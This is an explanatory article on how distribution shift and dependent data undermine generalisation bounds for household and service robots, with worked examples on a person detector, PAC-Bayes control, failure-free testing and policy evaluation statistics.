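# Distribution shift and the independence assumption in learning robots that work among people

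## What a generalisation bound promises and what it assumes

Distribution shift is any difference between how often each kind of situation occurs in the data used to train or calibrate a learned system and how often it occurs in use. These relative frequencies are called a distribution. Shift matters because the standard results of statistical learning theory, the mathematics of learning from examples, predict a system's future error rate from its past one on the assumption that all examples, past and future, come from one unchanging distribution and that no example affects another. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.

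Both assumptions are less likely to hold for robots that work among people. An industrial arm behind a fence does much the same thing in the same place all day. A robot in a home, a hospital or a street records long runs of almost identical camera images, moves between places that differ, and changes the scene by acting in it. The people around it also adapt to its habits and occasionally try to make it fail. Vapnik and Chervonenkis published the first influential work in the theory in 1971. By 2006, writers on robot ethics were asking what such results could guarantee for people who share a space with a learning robot.

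Suppose a household robot carries things between rooms, such as a glass of water from the kitchen or clean towels to the bathroom. Each time before it moves, a learned program called a detector processes the camera image and reports whether a person is in the robot's path. If it reports one, the robot waits. The manufacturer's engineers labelled 10,000 images by hand according to whether a person was in the way, and the detector is wrong on 200 of them, or 2%. The manufacturer would like to tell buyers how often the detector will be wrong in their homes.

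### Loss, risk and empirical risk

The theory starts from a loss function, a rule that assigns a cost to each prediction. The simplest rule for a detector charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Rosasco, in *Statistical Learning Theory*, a set of lecture slides for a course at MIT, lays out the rest of the standard framework. An example is a pair (x, y), here an image x and the correct answer y. A probability distribution P, fixed but unknown, governs these pairs: it determines how often each scene turns up and how likely it is, given the scene, that a person is in the path. The risk of a detector h is its expected loss on a pair from P:

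R(h) = E[loss(y, h(x))]

With the 0–1 loss this is simply the probability that h is wrong about the next image. The empirical risk is the average loss on the n examples at hand:

R̂(h) = (1/n) Σ loss(yᵢ, h(xᵢ))

In the example, the empirical risk is 2%. Nobody can compute the risk itself, because P is unknown. A generalisation bound is a statement that, with high probability over the sample, the risk exceeds the empirical risk by at most a specified amount.

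For the household robot, "independent" means knowing that image 17 shows a child in a dim hallway gives no information about image 18. "Identically distributed" means that all 10,000 images come from the same P, and so does every image the robot will record next year in a customer's home.

### Hoeffding's bound for one detector

Suppose that the engineers bought the detector from a supplier and use the 10,000 images only to check it. Let Zᵢ be 1 if the detector is wrong on image i and 0 if it is right. The Zᵢ then behave like tosses of a biased coin that lands heads with the unknown probability R, and R̂ is the share of heads. In 1963 Wassily Hoeffding proved a limit on how far that share strays from R. *AutoSpec* (2024), a paper on generating specifications for neural networks automatically, restates it for independent variables between 0 and 1 with a common mean:

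Pr(|R̂ − R| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The proof is short enough to outline. The dangerous direction is the one in which the sample makes the detector look better than it is, so write Dᵢ = R − Zᵢ for the amount by which the loss on image i falls below the risk. Markov's inequality limits the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a value t to the mean of the quantity divided by t. Apply it to exp(λ ΣDᵢ), where λ is any positive number:

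Pr(R − R̂ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−λnε) · E[exp(λ ΣDᵢ)]

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and for independent variables the expectation of a product equals the product of the expectations. The last term therefore splits into n factors of the form E[exp(λDᵢ)]. By Hoeffding's lemma, each factor is at most exp(λ²/8), because Dᵢ has mean zero and varies over a range of length 1. The right-hand side is then at most exp(−λnε + nλ²/8), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same argument covers the opposite direction, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

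Set the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality equal to a small probability δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is 3.69 and the margin is 1.36 percentage points, so the manufacturer can put the risk at no more than about 3.4%. The 95% describes how the result varies between random samples. If many teams each collected their own 10,000 images, the detector's true risk would lie outside the stated margin for at most one team in twenty. The margin is proportional to 1/√n, so reducing it to 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.8 million images.

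### Choosing among many detectors

Engineers usually pick a detector because it did well on the images they have. The argument above then fails, because the chosen detector depends on the sample and its errors on those images can no longer be treated as independent trials with an error probability fixed in advance. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a thesis on the limits of generalisation theory, identifies this dependence as the reason Hoeffding's inequality cannot be applied directly.

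Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares the problem to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. A large field is more likely to include a good archer, but if it also includes a great many poor ones, one of them will probably hit the centre by luck and be chosen. Suppose a million detectors are each wrong on 10% of images and are tested on just 100. A given detector gets all 100 right with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. On average, about 27 of the million would make no mistakes on the test, though each would still be wrong on 10% of images in general.

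The repair, in the account of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, is to use Hoeffding's inequality for each candidate and then a union bound: the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. With N candidates, the probability that any of them has an empirical risk more than ε away from its true risk is at most 2N exp(−2nε²). Solving for ε as before gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all N detectors at once,

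R ≤ R̂ + √( (ln N + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

The inequality covers every candidate simultaneously, so it holds for whichever one the engineers pick, however they choose it. If they picked from a million candidates, ln N is 13.8, the margin grows to 2.96 points, and the bound on the risk rises from about 3.4% to about 5.0%. A millionfold increase in candidates adds only 1.6 points because the margin depends on the logarithm of N. *From Approximation to Emergence* interprets the result as a form of Occam's razor, since ln N is in effect the length of the description needed to single out one candidate (20 bits for a million). A rule with a short description is unlikely to fit many examples by chance.

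The bound is much tighter if the chosen detector made no mistakes on the sample. Its risk is then at most (ln N + ln(1/δ))/n, the form that *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (2024) gives for the case in which a perfect candidate exists. For a million candidates and 10,000 images, that is 0.17%. The bound is tighter because a detector with risk above ε makes no mistakes on n independent images with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

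For infinite classes, VC theory (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) replaces ln N with the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way. *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (2020) gives the resulting sample size as of the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². Bounds of this kind are often too loose to be useful for large networks, even on perfectly i.i.d. data. For example, a network with 100 million 32-bit weights is one of 2 to the power 3.2 billion possible detectors. With that N and 10,000 images, the finite-class formula gives a margin of about 333, although risk cannot exceed 1.

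Practitioners routinely avoid this looseness by keeping some images out of training and testing the finished detector on those. The detector was chosen without using the test images, so N is 1 and the bound no longer depends on the size of the network. If the engineers use the same test images to choose between 20 versions, N is 20 and the bound rises from 3.4% to 3.8%. A manufacturer with a good test set can therefore ignore most of the trouble that theorists have with large networks, but the i.i.d. assumption must hold for the test set just as it did for the training set.

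### Where each half of the assumption enters the proof

The proof uses independence to replace the expectation of a product with a product of expectations. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 10,000 images are copies of one image. Then ΣDᵢ equals nD₁, the expectation no longer factors, and the same steps give at best exp(−2ε²). This bound does not depend on n, so the 10,000 images give no better guarantee than one image would. Real camera data lie between this case and full independence, depending on how strongly neighbouring images resemble each other.

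Hoeffding's inequality does not require the images to be identically distributed. If they are independent but come from different sources, the empirical risk is still close to the detector's average error rate across those sources, weighted by the number of images from each. However, that average can no longer be assumed to match the error rate in future use. Suppose 7,500 of the images come from the manufacturer's own test flat, where the detector is wrong 1% of the time, and 2,500 come from real homes, where it is wrong 5% of the time. The average is 2%, the engineers observe a rate very close to that, and the formula gives a bound of 3.4%. The proof is still valid, but the bound applies to this mix of sources, and a buyer in a real home gets an error rate of 5%.

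In general, when a robot breaks the theorem's premise, the theorem remains true, because it is a conditional statement, but it no longer applies. The 3.4% figure then has no more support than any other guess, and the actual error rate could as easily be lower as higher.

Rosasco tells students that real data hardly ever satisfy the i.i.d. assumption, but that the model has still proved useful. He says that theorists can relax independence without changing the framework much, but that they need substantially different frameworks to drop identical distribution, such as sequential prediction and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). One way to relax independence is to use mixing processes, in which the dependence between examples fades as the distance between them grows. No method can do without assumptions, because by the "no free lunch" theorem every learning algorithm has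 some problem on which it needs an arbitrarily large number of examples.

In *Toward a Theory of Embodied Statistical Learning*, the roboticists Burfoot, Lungarella and Kuniyoshi pointed out that a robot's data arrive as a stream, and that samples cut from it are never i.i.d. because each video frame depends strongly on the one before. They added that a robot also breaks the assumption when it uses the first half of its data to decide how to collect the second half. They proposed abandoning the standard formulation and having the robot learn by compressing its sensor stream as tightly as possible. That may be a good way to learn, but a compression rate does not bound how often the robot will overlook a person.

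### Whether a user manual could contain a guarantee

Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, asked what this means for buyers, who would like to read in the user manual that the robot is "guaranteed to behave so-and-so if normal operational conditions are fulfilled". The question is whether any manufacturer could honestly print that.

The question came out of a dispute about responsibility. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that programmers, manufacturers and users cannot predict what a learning robot will do, so none of them controls it or can be responsible for the damage it causes, which leaves a "responsibility gap". Marino and Tamburrini replied that a lack of control at most rules out moral blame. They pointed out that the law has long held parents liable for their children and producers for their goods without proof that they controlled the chain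 of events.

Marino and Tamburrini addressed the technical question using PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Like the bounds above, it guarantees a small error with high probability for examples from some fixed distribution, but it also requires the learner to finish in a reasonable amount of computing time. They doubted that manufacturers could certify a robot on this basis. Some simple-looking problems are provably beyond PAC learning, they wrote, and for others nobody may be able to verify the theorem's background assumptions. The learning methods that engineers used depended on a further hypothesis, that the training and test examples were "representative" of the problem. Marino and Tamburrini called this hypothesis fallible and thought it as hard to justify as any inference from observed to unobserved cases, which is the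 philosophers' problem of induction.

Two later works continued the argument. Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008), in *Learning robots interacting with humans*, stressed that every successful case of learning rests on conjectural background hypotheses. They extended the point to reinforcement learning, which works only if the designer's assumptions about the environment are correct. They noted that even an "unsociable" robot, whose overall rule is easy to state, becomes much less reliable as its surroundings grow more cluttered. They also called for research on how to anticipate harmful errors and cope with them. Tamburrini (2009), in *Robot ethics*, applied the same reflections on models of learning and of robot–environment interaction to questions of autonomy and responsibility.

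### How well the 2006 argument holds up

Some learning problems are hard only because the learner must give its answer in a particular form. A 1988 paper by Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant gives an example, using rules that join two "and" conditions with an "or". For the household robot, such a rule might be to report a person if the object is warm and moving, or if it is upright and near the door. Pitt and Valiant showed, on a standard assumption of complexity theory, that no efficient learner can always find a good rule of this form if its answer must have the same form. The difficulty goes away if the learner can answer in a different form. The robot's rule is logically equivalent to a list of four conditions that must all hold: warm or upright, warm or near the door, moving or upright, moving or near the door. A learner can write down every possible two-part condition of this kind, strike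 out each one that some image with a person fails to meet, and keep the rest. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are fewer than a thousand conditions to check.

The obstacle was computing time, not a shortage of data. There are at most 9²⁰ rules of the original form over 20 features, and with 10,000 images the finite-class bound gives a margin of 4.9 points that holds for all of them at once.

Marino and Tamburrini also objected that PAC learning assumes noise-free labels and a class of candidates that contains a close approximation of the target. They asked what the target function would be for pictures of tigers, and how one would recognise its approximations. These are fair objections to the original framework, but agnostic learning makes neither assumption. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a set of class notes, treats the case in which no target function need exist and the learner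 picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the sample. The finite-class bound above covers this case, since its derivation does not require a perfect detector. It also guarantees that the risk of the chosen detector exceeds that of the best candidate by at most twice the margin, or 5.9 points in the example with a million candidates. However, the bound applies to disagreements with the labels, so if 1% of the labels are wrong, the true error rate can be up to a point higher than the bound.

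Representativeness is a harder problem, and Marino and Tamburrini if anything gave the theory too much credit on it. They contrasted PAC learning, which they said needs only randomly chosen examples, with practical methods, which need representative ones. But "randomly chosen" in the theorem means chosen from the same distribution that will produce the future cases, so the theorem requires representativeness too. They also conflated representativeness with overfitting, the tendency of a learner to fit accidents of its sample, and cited a study in which overfitting lowered the accuracy of decision trees by 10–25% on most problems. The ln N term accounts for overfitting, on training and test data alike, as long as the engineers count every candidate they tried, but no term in the formula accounts for a sample from the wrong distribution.

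The position is less hopeless than the comparison with the problem of induction suggests, because a manufacturer can sometimes make the assumption true by design. If it draws 500 addresses at random from the list of people who have ordered the robot and collects images there, the sample represents those customers' homes as they are that month. The sample does not represent the homes of customers who have not ordered yet, or the same homes after the furniture has moved and a baby has arrived, although the user manual also applies to them.

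### How often and how badly

Marino and Tamburrini also object that a generalisation bound limits how often errors happen but not how bad they are. Even when every assumption holds, the theory does not guarantee that the rare departures from correct behaviour "will not be particularly disastrous". The 0–1 loss treats a false alarm, which makes the robot wait a few seconds unnecessarily, the same as a missed person, which may lead it to drive into somebody's legs with a tray of hot drinks. Two detectors can have the same 2% error even if one makes only false alarms and the other only misses people.

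One response is to change the loss, for example to 1 for a false alarm and 1,000 for a miss. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but its margin grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. For one fixed detector and 10,000 images, the margin becomes 13.6 units per decision, equivalent to a miss on 1.4% of all decisions. Inequalities that account for the variance, such as Bernstein's, give smaller margins when misses are rare. Somebody still has to decide beforehand how much loss to assign to an injury, and the result is still an average, in which many harmless decisions can offset a terrible one.

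The alternative is to bound the misses separately. Santoro and colleagues referred here to false negatives and to ROC curves, which plot the share of real cases that a detector finds against its share of false alarms as the threshold varies. Separate bounds are more informative but need more data, because only images with a person in the path count towards the miss rate. If 500 of the 10,000 images show a person in the path and the detector misses 10 of them, the observed miss rate is again 2%, but the margin is now 6.1 points and the bound is 8.1%. If 20 of the 500 show a small child and the detector finds the child in all 20, the formula for a faultless record still gives an upper bound of 15% on its miss rate for small children.

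## How many independent examples a robot's data contain

Suppose the manufacturer of the household robot wants a smaller margin than 10,000 images can give. It takes a robot to ten homes and records 10,000 frames in each. If all 100,000 frames were independent, the Hoeffding margin at 95% would be 0.4 percentage points. But frames from the same home resemble each other, so the recording may predict errors in new homes only as well as about a hundred independent frames would.

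### Why robot data are correlated

At 30 frames per second, 10,000 frames are about five and a half minutes of video. If the detector misses a woman in a beige cardigan on a beige sofa, it will probably miss her again in the next thirty frames. Other similarities last longer. Every episode (one run of the robot on a task, from start to finish) in the same home has the same floors, lamps and family, even if the episodes are weeks apart. Demonstrations by one operator share that operator's habits, such as always reaching for a mug from the right. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, lists shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation as reasons robot trials may be correlated.

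If a fleet of a thousand robots runs the same software version in a thousand independently chosen homes, the robots' records are independent evidence about that version. They are closer to a single observation about the manufacturer's software in general, because a fault in the version appears in all thousand robots. Whether examples count as independent therefore depends on what the manufacturer wants to predict. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, applies the same reasoning to claims about unseen objects, where the relevant sample size is the number of objects the robot tried, however often it tried each one.

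### Effective sample size for data from several homes

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several members of one household, and their formula carries over. Suppose there are n frames in total, m from each home. The detector's errors on any two frames from the same home have correlation ρ, and errors in different homes are uncorrelated. If a single error has variance σ², the total number of errors in one home has variance mσ² from the individual frames plus m(m − 1)ρσ² from the pairs of frames. Adding up the n/m homes and dividing by n² gives the variance of the empirical risk:

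Var(R̂) = (σ²/n) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For independent frames it would be σ²/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent examples that would give the same precision:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ten homes, 10,000 frames per home and ρ = 0.1, the denominator is about 1,001 and the effective n is about 100. Longer recordings would hardly help, because as m grows the effective n approaches the number of homes divided by ρ, which is also 100. Labelling 100 frames in each of 1,000 homes would produce the same total of 100,000 labelled frames, but the effective n would be about 9,200.

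A correlation of 0.1 between errors in the same home can make a risk bound fail far more often than intended. For errors that are either 0 or 1, this correlation ρ equals the variance of the error rate between homes divided by R(1 − R), where R is the overall risk. Suppose the detector is wrong on 0.5% of frames in 90% of homes and on 15.5% of frames in the other 10%, which have a dark corridor. Its risk is then 2% and ρ is about 0.1. A random sample of ten homes has a 35% chance of including none with a dark corridor. In that case the engineers observe an error rate of about 0.5%, add the margin for 100,000 independent frames and report a risk below 1%. Their bound therefore fails about one time in three, although it was meant to fail at most one time in twenty.

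They could not detect the problem from the data, because ten similar homes would give an estimate of ρ close to zero. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) describes a simulated benchmark for industrial robots that has the same difficulty with jobs a robot carries out one after another without a reset. Each job depends on the state in which earlier jobs left the workplace, so the statistical unit has to be the whole run. When there are few runs, the usual corrections for clustered data can be unreliable.

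Putting an effective n of 100 into Hoeffding's formula gives a margin of about 14 points. This is only a heuristic, because the effective n matches the variance but does not make the frames independent. A rigorous alternative is to treat each home as one example, with the detector's error rate in that home, a number between 0 and 1, as the loss. If the manufacturer drew the homes independently, Hoeffding's inequality holds for them however strongly the frames within a home depend on each other. With 10 homes, the margin is about 43 points.

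### Blocking, for dependence that fades with time

Within one home, some of the dependence fades with time. Knowing who is in the hallway now helps predict who will be there in a second, but is little help in predicting who will be there in three hours. The mixing processes mentioned earlier model such data, and *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2008) gives the standard definitions. A process is stationary if all stretches of the same length have the same distribution. The coefficient β(k) measures how much knowing the past changes the probabilities of events at least k steps later. It is the total variation distance between the distributions with and without that knowledge, averaged over possible pasts. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event. The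 process is β-mixing if β(k) goes to zero as k grows. The stricter condition of φ-mixing uses the worst possible past instead of the average.

The main proof technique is blocking, which goes back to Sergei Bernstein in 1927 and which Bin Yu adapted to learning theory in 1994. Suppose the robot records for eleven hours in one home, which gives 1.2 million frames, and that β(k) = exp(−k/300), so that the dependence falls by a factor of e every ten seconds. Exponential decay of this kind is typical of Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one, as *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains. The argument has four steps:

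1. Cut the recording into 400 consecutive blocks of 3,000 frames, or 100 seconds each, and set the even-numbered blocks aside. Gaps of 100 seconds now separate the 200 odd-numbered blocks.
2. Replace these with 200 imaginary blocks that have the same distribution but are fully independent of each other. By Yu's lemma, this changes the probability of any event by at most (μ − 1)β(a), where μ is the number of blocks and a is the gap in frames. Here that is 199 × exp(−10), or 0.9%.
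3. Take the detector's error rate in each imaginary block. These are 200 independent numbers between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with n = 200.
4. Repeat the argument for the even-numbered blocks. The empirical risk is the mean of the odd and even averages, so it can miss the true risk by ε only if at least one of them does. By the union bound, the probability of this is at most 4 exp(−400ε²) plus twice 0.9%.

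Setting the total to 5% gives a margin of 11 points, compared with 0.12 points for 1.2 million independent frames. The engineers cannot solve this by using shorter blocks. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) explains that wider gaps bring the blocks closer to independence but leave fewer of them. With blocks of 50 seconds, the penalty in the second step would be 399 × exp(−5), which is more than 1, so the bound would guarantee nothing.

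### When slow mixing costs less than blocking suggests

Blocking reduces 3,000 frames to a single example. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, note that this loss is right only in the worst case, in which the process repeats each data point for the length of a whole block. They trace part of the loss to Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the block totals. Bernstein's inequality also uses their variance. For independent blocks of k frames, it guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

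R − R̂ ≤ 2√( V ln(1/δ) / n ) + 4k ln(1/δ) / (3n)

where V is the variance of the number of errors in a block, divided by k. If errors within a block have correlation ρ, V equals σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ), so V/n is σ² divided by the effective n. The clustered-sample formula thus reappears inside a rigorous bound. The block length itself enters only through the last term, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

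Each home can serve as a block. For 1,000 homes with 100 frames each, a risk of 2% and ρ = 0.1, the two terms are 0.5 and 0.4 points, so the margin is 0.9 points. Hoeffding's inequality with homes as units would give a margin of 4.3 points. For ten homes, the second term alone is 40 points. Both calculations with these two terms assume that the engineers know the variance. If they have to estimate it, the margin grows, and with only ten homes the estimate may be badly wrong.

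This bound is for a detector that the engineers chose beforehand. In *Learning with little mixing*, Ziemann and Tu (2022) had already proved a stronger result for learning an unknown function from noisy measurements by least squares. For example, the robot might learn how far it rolls after braking, given its speed and the type of floor. After an initial period, the burn-in, the error shrinks at the same rate as it would for independent data, up to constant factors. Slow mixing lengthens the burn-in but does not affect the rate afterwards, because each measurement contains fresh noise. Even if the robot brakes twenty times on the same rug, averaging the twenty measured distances makes its estimate for that rug more precise.

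The result requires that the true function be among the candidates and that nothing in the past help to predict the noise. A detector's labels could easily violate the second condition, since an annotator who mistakes a coat stand for a person will do so in every frame that shows it. The result also requires a condition called hypercontractivity. If f is the difference between a candidate and the true function, the average of f⁴ along the recording must be at most C times the α-th power of the average of f², where α is greater than 1 and C is the same for all candidates. With α = 2, a candidate that is off by 1 on a fraction p of the frames and exactly right on the rest meets this condition only if p is at least 1/C. The condition thus excludes candidates that fail only in extremely rare situations, which are the ones a safety engineer would worry about.

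Later work relaxed some of these conditions. Ziemann and colleagues removed the requirement that the true function be among the candidates, provided the class of candidates is convex. *Generalization for slowly mixing processes* (2023) gives a bound in which the mixing time adds to the required sample size instead of multiplying it, but the bound requires φ-mixing and essentially low-dimensional data. However, Ziemann and Tu cite a 2020 proof by Nagaraj and colleagues that the full loss from slow mixing is unavoidable in the worst case for linear regression when no candidate is exactly right.

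All these results still require a distribution that doesn't change and test data drawn from it. Ziemann and Tu, for instance, measure the error on a fresh recording with the same distribution as the one used for training. Mohri and Rostamizadeh object that future data from a dependent process normally depend on the training data. Their own bounds allow for this but assume that the process is stationary. Eleven hours of data from a family home are not stationary if everyone leaves at eight and comes back at five.

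A recording also mixes only towards the distribution of data from the home where the robot made it. If the manufacturer picks one home at random and films there for a year, the same wallpaper appears in the first frame and the last. Relative to the population of all homes, β(k) never falls to zero, and dividing the recording into blocks still leaves a sample of one home.

### A whole environment as one example

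*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) develops a theory of robot learning in which each independent example is an environment rather than a frame. An environment is everything outside the robot that affects an episode, such as the furniture, a gust of wind or the object the robot has to grasp. A policy, the rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does, runs for one episode in each environment and receives a penalty between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a collision. The theory requires the environments to be independent draws from one distribution. Frames within an episode can depend on each other in any way, and on the robot's movements, because the whole episode yields a single number.

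The bound is for a randomised policy. Before looking at any training environment, the engineers fix a probability distribution P₀ over the weights of the robot's neural network. Training then produces another distribution, P, from which the robot draws its weights. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training environments,

C(P) ≤ Ĉ(P) + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

Here C(P) is the expected cost in a new environment and Ĉ(P) is the average cost in the training environments. KL(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(P/P₀) under P, which measures how far training has moved the distribution from P₀. It takes the place of ln N in the finite-class bound, and equals ln N when P₀ gives equal probability to N policies and P selects one of them. A large network can therefore have a useful bound if P stays close to P₀. Majumdar and colleagues train their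 policies by minimising the right-hand side of the bound. With 1,000 environments and δ = 0.05, the margin is 6.0 points if P equals P₀ and 9.3 points if the divergence is 10.

In one experiment, they trained a small drone to avoid obstacles in 1,000 simulated environments. The bound guaranteed that, on average, it would cross at least 88.6% of new environments without a collision. In 20 real flights inside a netted area, it succeeded 18 times. This result agrees with the guarantee but is weak evidence for it, since 18 successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 70% to 97%. The guarantee also applied only to environments like the simulated ones, so the real flights mainly tested whether the simulator was realistic enough.

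The guarantee is useful to a manufacturer but of little use to an individual buyer. A household robot could satisfy the 88.6% figure by never colliding in eight homes out of nine and colliding on every trip in the ninth. The randomisation is less of an obstacle, because the bound also has a version for a single policy that the engineers draw once from P and then keep, which is closer to what a manufacturer would sell. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) uses this version.

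### Trials without a failure

The earlier bound for a detector that makes no mistakes on its sample also applies when engineers test a finished robot and it completes n independent trials without a failure. For a single robot, they can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, or about 1% after 300 trials.

If a harm can happen at any time, at a rate of r per hour, the probability that none occurs in a test of T hours is exp(−rT). To show with 95% confidence that a harm occurs less than once in 100,000 hours, the manufacturer needs about 300,000 hours without one. That is 34 years of continuous operation for one robot, or 125 days for a hundred robots. If one harm occurs during the test, the manufacturer needs about 474,000 hours in total. Even a robot ten times safer than required has a 26% chance of causing at least one harm in the first 300,000 hours.

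These figures also depend on the trials being independent. If the 300 clean trials took place in ten homes, thirty in each, the robot could still fail every time in some other kind of home. Counting homes instead of trials, the upper limit on the share of such homes is 26%, since a sample of ten would miss a kind of home that makes up 26% of the total about one time in twenty.

He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, call this problem the "curse of rarity" because serious failures are so infrequent that most data contain almost no information about them. They cite a threshold for aircraft of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour, which would take three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate by testing alone. They think it unrealistic to prove that a household robot or a self-driving car is safe in every possible situation, and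 propose that developers instead prove an upper limit on the remaining risk and lower it step by step.

Their analysis distinguishes three reasons why a test record can differ from the true failure rate. The first is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of trials grows. The second is that the robot may behave differently in the test than in use, and the third is that the test scenarios may occur with different frequencies than in the real world. More trials do not reduce the second and third, and the 3/n rule does not account for them.

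### How roboticists compare policies

Most published robot experiments are much smaller than this. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) say in *AnyRank* that each policy usually gets 20 to 30 hardware trials, because the trials take so much time and labour. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot policies automatically, gives 95% intervals for ten trials. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, and five out of ten with anything from 24% to 76%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about a single task, which reduces the margin of error near a 50% success rate from about 30 percentage points to 10.

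Differences between policies are even harder to measure. *Physical AI* notes that a difference between 60% and 70% success over 20 trials may be noise. Two policies with the same true success rate of 65% would differ by at least 10 percentage points in about 60% of such comparisons. Large projects do not always report this uncertainty. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, RoboArena ran hundreds of double-blind comparisons at seven institutions but published neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy.

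*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) points out that running more trials because a result is unclear invalidates the usual tests, which require the number of trials to be chosen in advance. An evaluator who applies a 5% test after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, will find a difference between two equally good policies about 14% of the time. The paper's method, STEP, fixes a maximum number of trials and spreads the permitted 5% risk of a false positive over all the points at which the evaluator might stop. After each pair of trials, the evaluator uses the two success counts to decide whether to continue or declare a winner. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to partial credit, for instance for a robot that picks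 up the glass but does not deliver it, and reports that testing sequentially required 25–35% fewer simulated trials.

Ranking many policies creates more chances for error. Ten policies make 45 pairs, so to get the whole ranking right with 95% confidence, a union bound allows each comparison an error probability of only 0.11%. The method of Badithela and colleagues starts by dividing the 5% among the comparisons in a similar way, but whenever it settles one, it reassigns that comparison's share to those still undecided. It also runs new trials on the policies where they are most useful, and it needed up to 50% fewer trials than other rigorous methods.

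Simulation can replace some of the hardware trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a small number of real trials with many simulated ones to get a valid confidence interval for real performance. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a method of this type that needed up to a quarter fewer real trials when simulated and real outcomes were closely correlated, but no fewer otherwise.

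### Hand-picked trial conditions

These methods make better use of a small number of trials, but they assume that the trials are a random sample. Snyder and colleagues' first assumption, which they call standard in statistical testing, is that the starting state of every trial is drawn independently from one distribution. A tester who marks twenty spots on a kitchen counter and puts the glass on each in turn violates this assumption. The success rate then describes only those twenty spots, and the confidence interval has no clear meaning for the rest of the counter. The problem is worse if the tester avoids spots where the glass might fall, or blames a loose cable and repeats the trial only when the robot has failed.

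As with the random draw of customers' addresses, testers can make the independence assumption true by design if they use a random number generator to choose from a long list of rooms, objects and positions. Any difference between the list and real homes is part of the error in scenario frequencies that He and colleagues identify.

Testers also have a good reason not to sample at random. If a child runs in front of the robot once in 1,000 trips, 1,000 random trips will include about one such case, and engineers learn far more by staging it 1,000 times with a dummy. He and colleagues suggest importance sampling, which means running dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then weighting the results by the true frequencies. If the robot fails to stop in 20 of the 1,000 staged runs, the estimated failure rate is 2% of one in 1,000, or 2 failures per 100,000 trips.

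The estimate is only as accurate as the frequency used to calculate it. In a home where a child runs out once in 100 trips, the same robot fails 20 times per 100,000 trips. The manufacturer cannot learn the true frequency from staged runs, so it has to measure how often children run out in the homes where it will sell the robot.

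## How homes, objects and people differ from the training data

A manufacturer that measures how often children run in front of its robot will get a different answer in each home. Homes also differ in lighting, furniture, belongings and residents. These differences exist before the robot first moves, and it could not remove them by behaving carefully.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let P be the distribution of the training data and Q the distribution in one buyer's home. The probability of an image x and its answer y can be factored as P(x) · P(y|x), the probability of the image times the probability of the answer given the image, or as P(y) · P(x|y). Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, classify shifts by which of these factors changes from P to Q.

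Under covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. For example, images of a hallway with one orange lamp and a tall coat stand were rare in the training data, but the rule for what counts as a person in the path is unchanged. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone whose vision model learned from daytime images and then has to work at night.

Under label shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. Suppose the robot's person detector misses 10% of people and raises a false alarm on 1% of empty paths. On an ordinary day, someone is in the path in 5% of images, and the detector is wrong 1.45% of the time. At a family gathering, someone is in the path in 40% of images, and the overall error rate rises to 4.6% even though the miss and false alarm rates haven't changed. More dangerously, the chance that somebody is in the path when the detector reports it clear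 rises from 0.5% to 6.3%.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x). Suppose the robot also learns to respond to gestures, and a raised palm means "stop" in the homes where the engineers collected data but "come here, I'll take that" in another household. The images look the same, but the correct response has changed. Concept shift can also be gradual. Sinha and colleagues mention a drone whose motors wear out, so a learned model of how it moves slowly becomes wrong.

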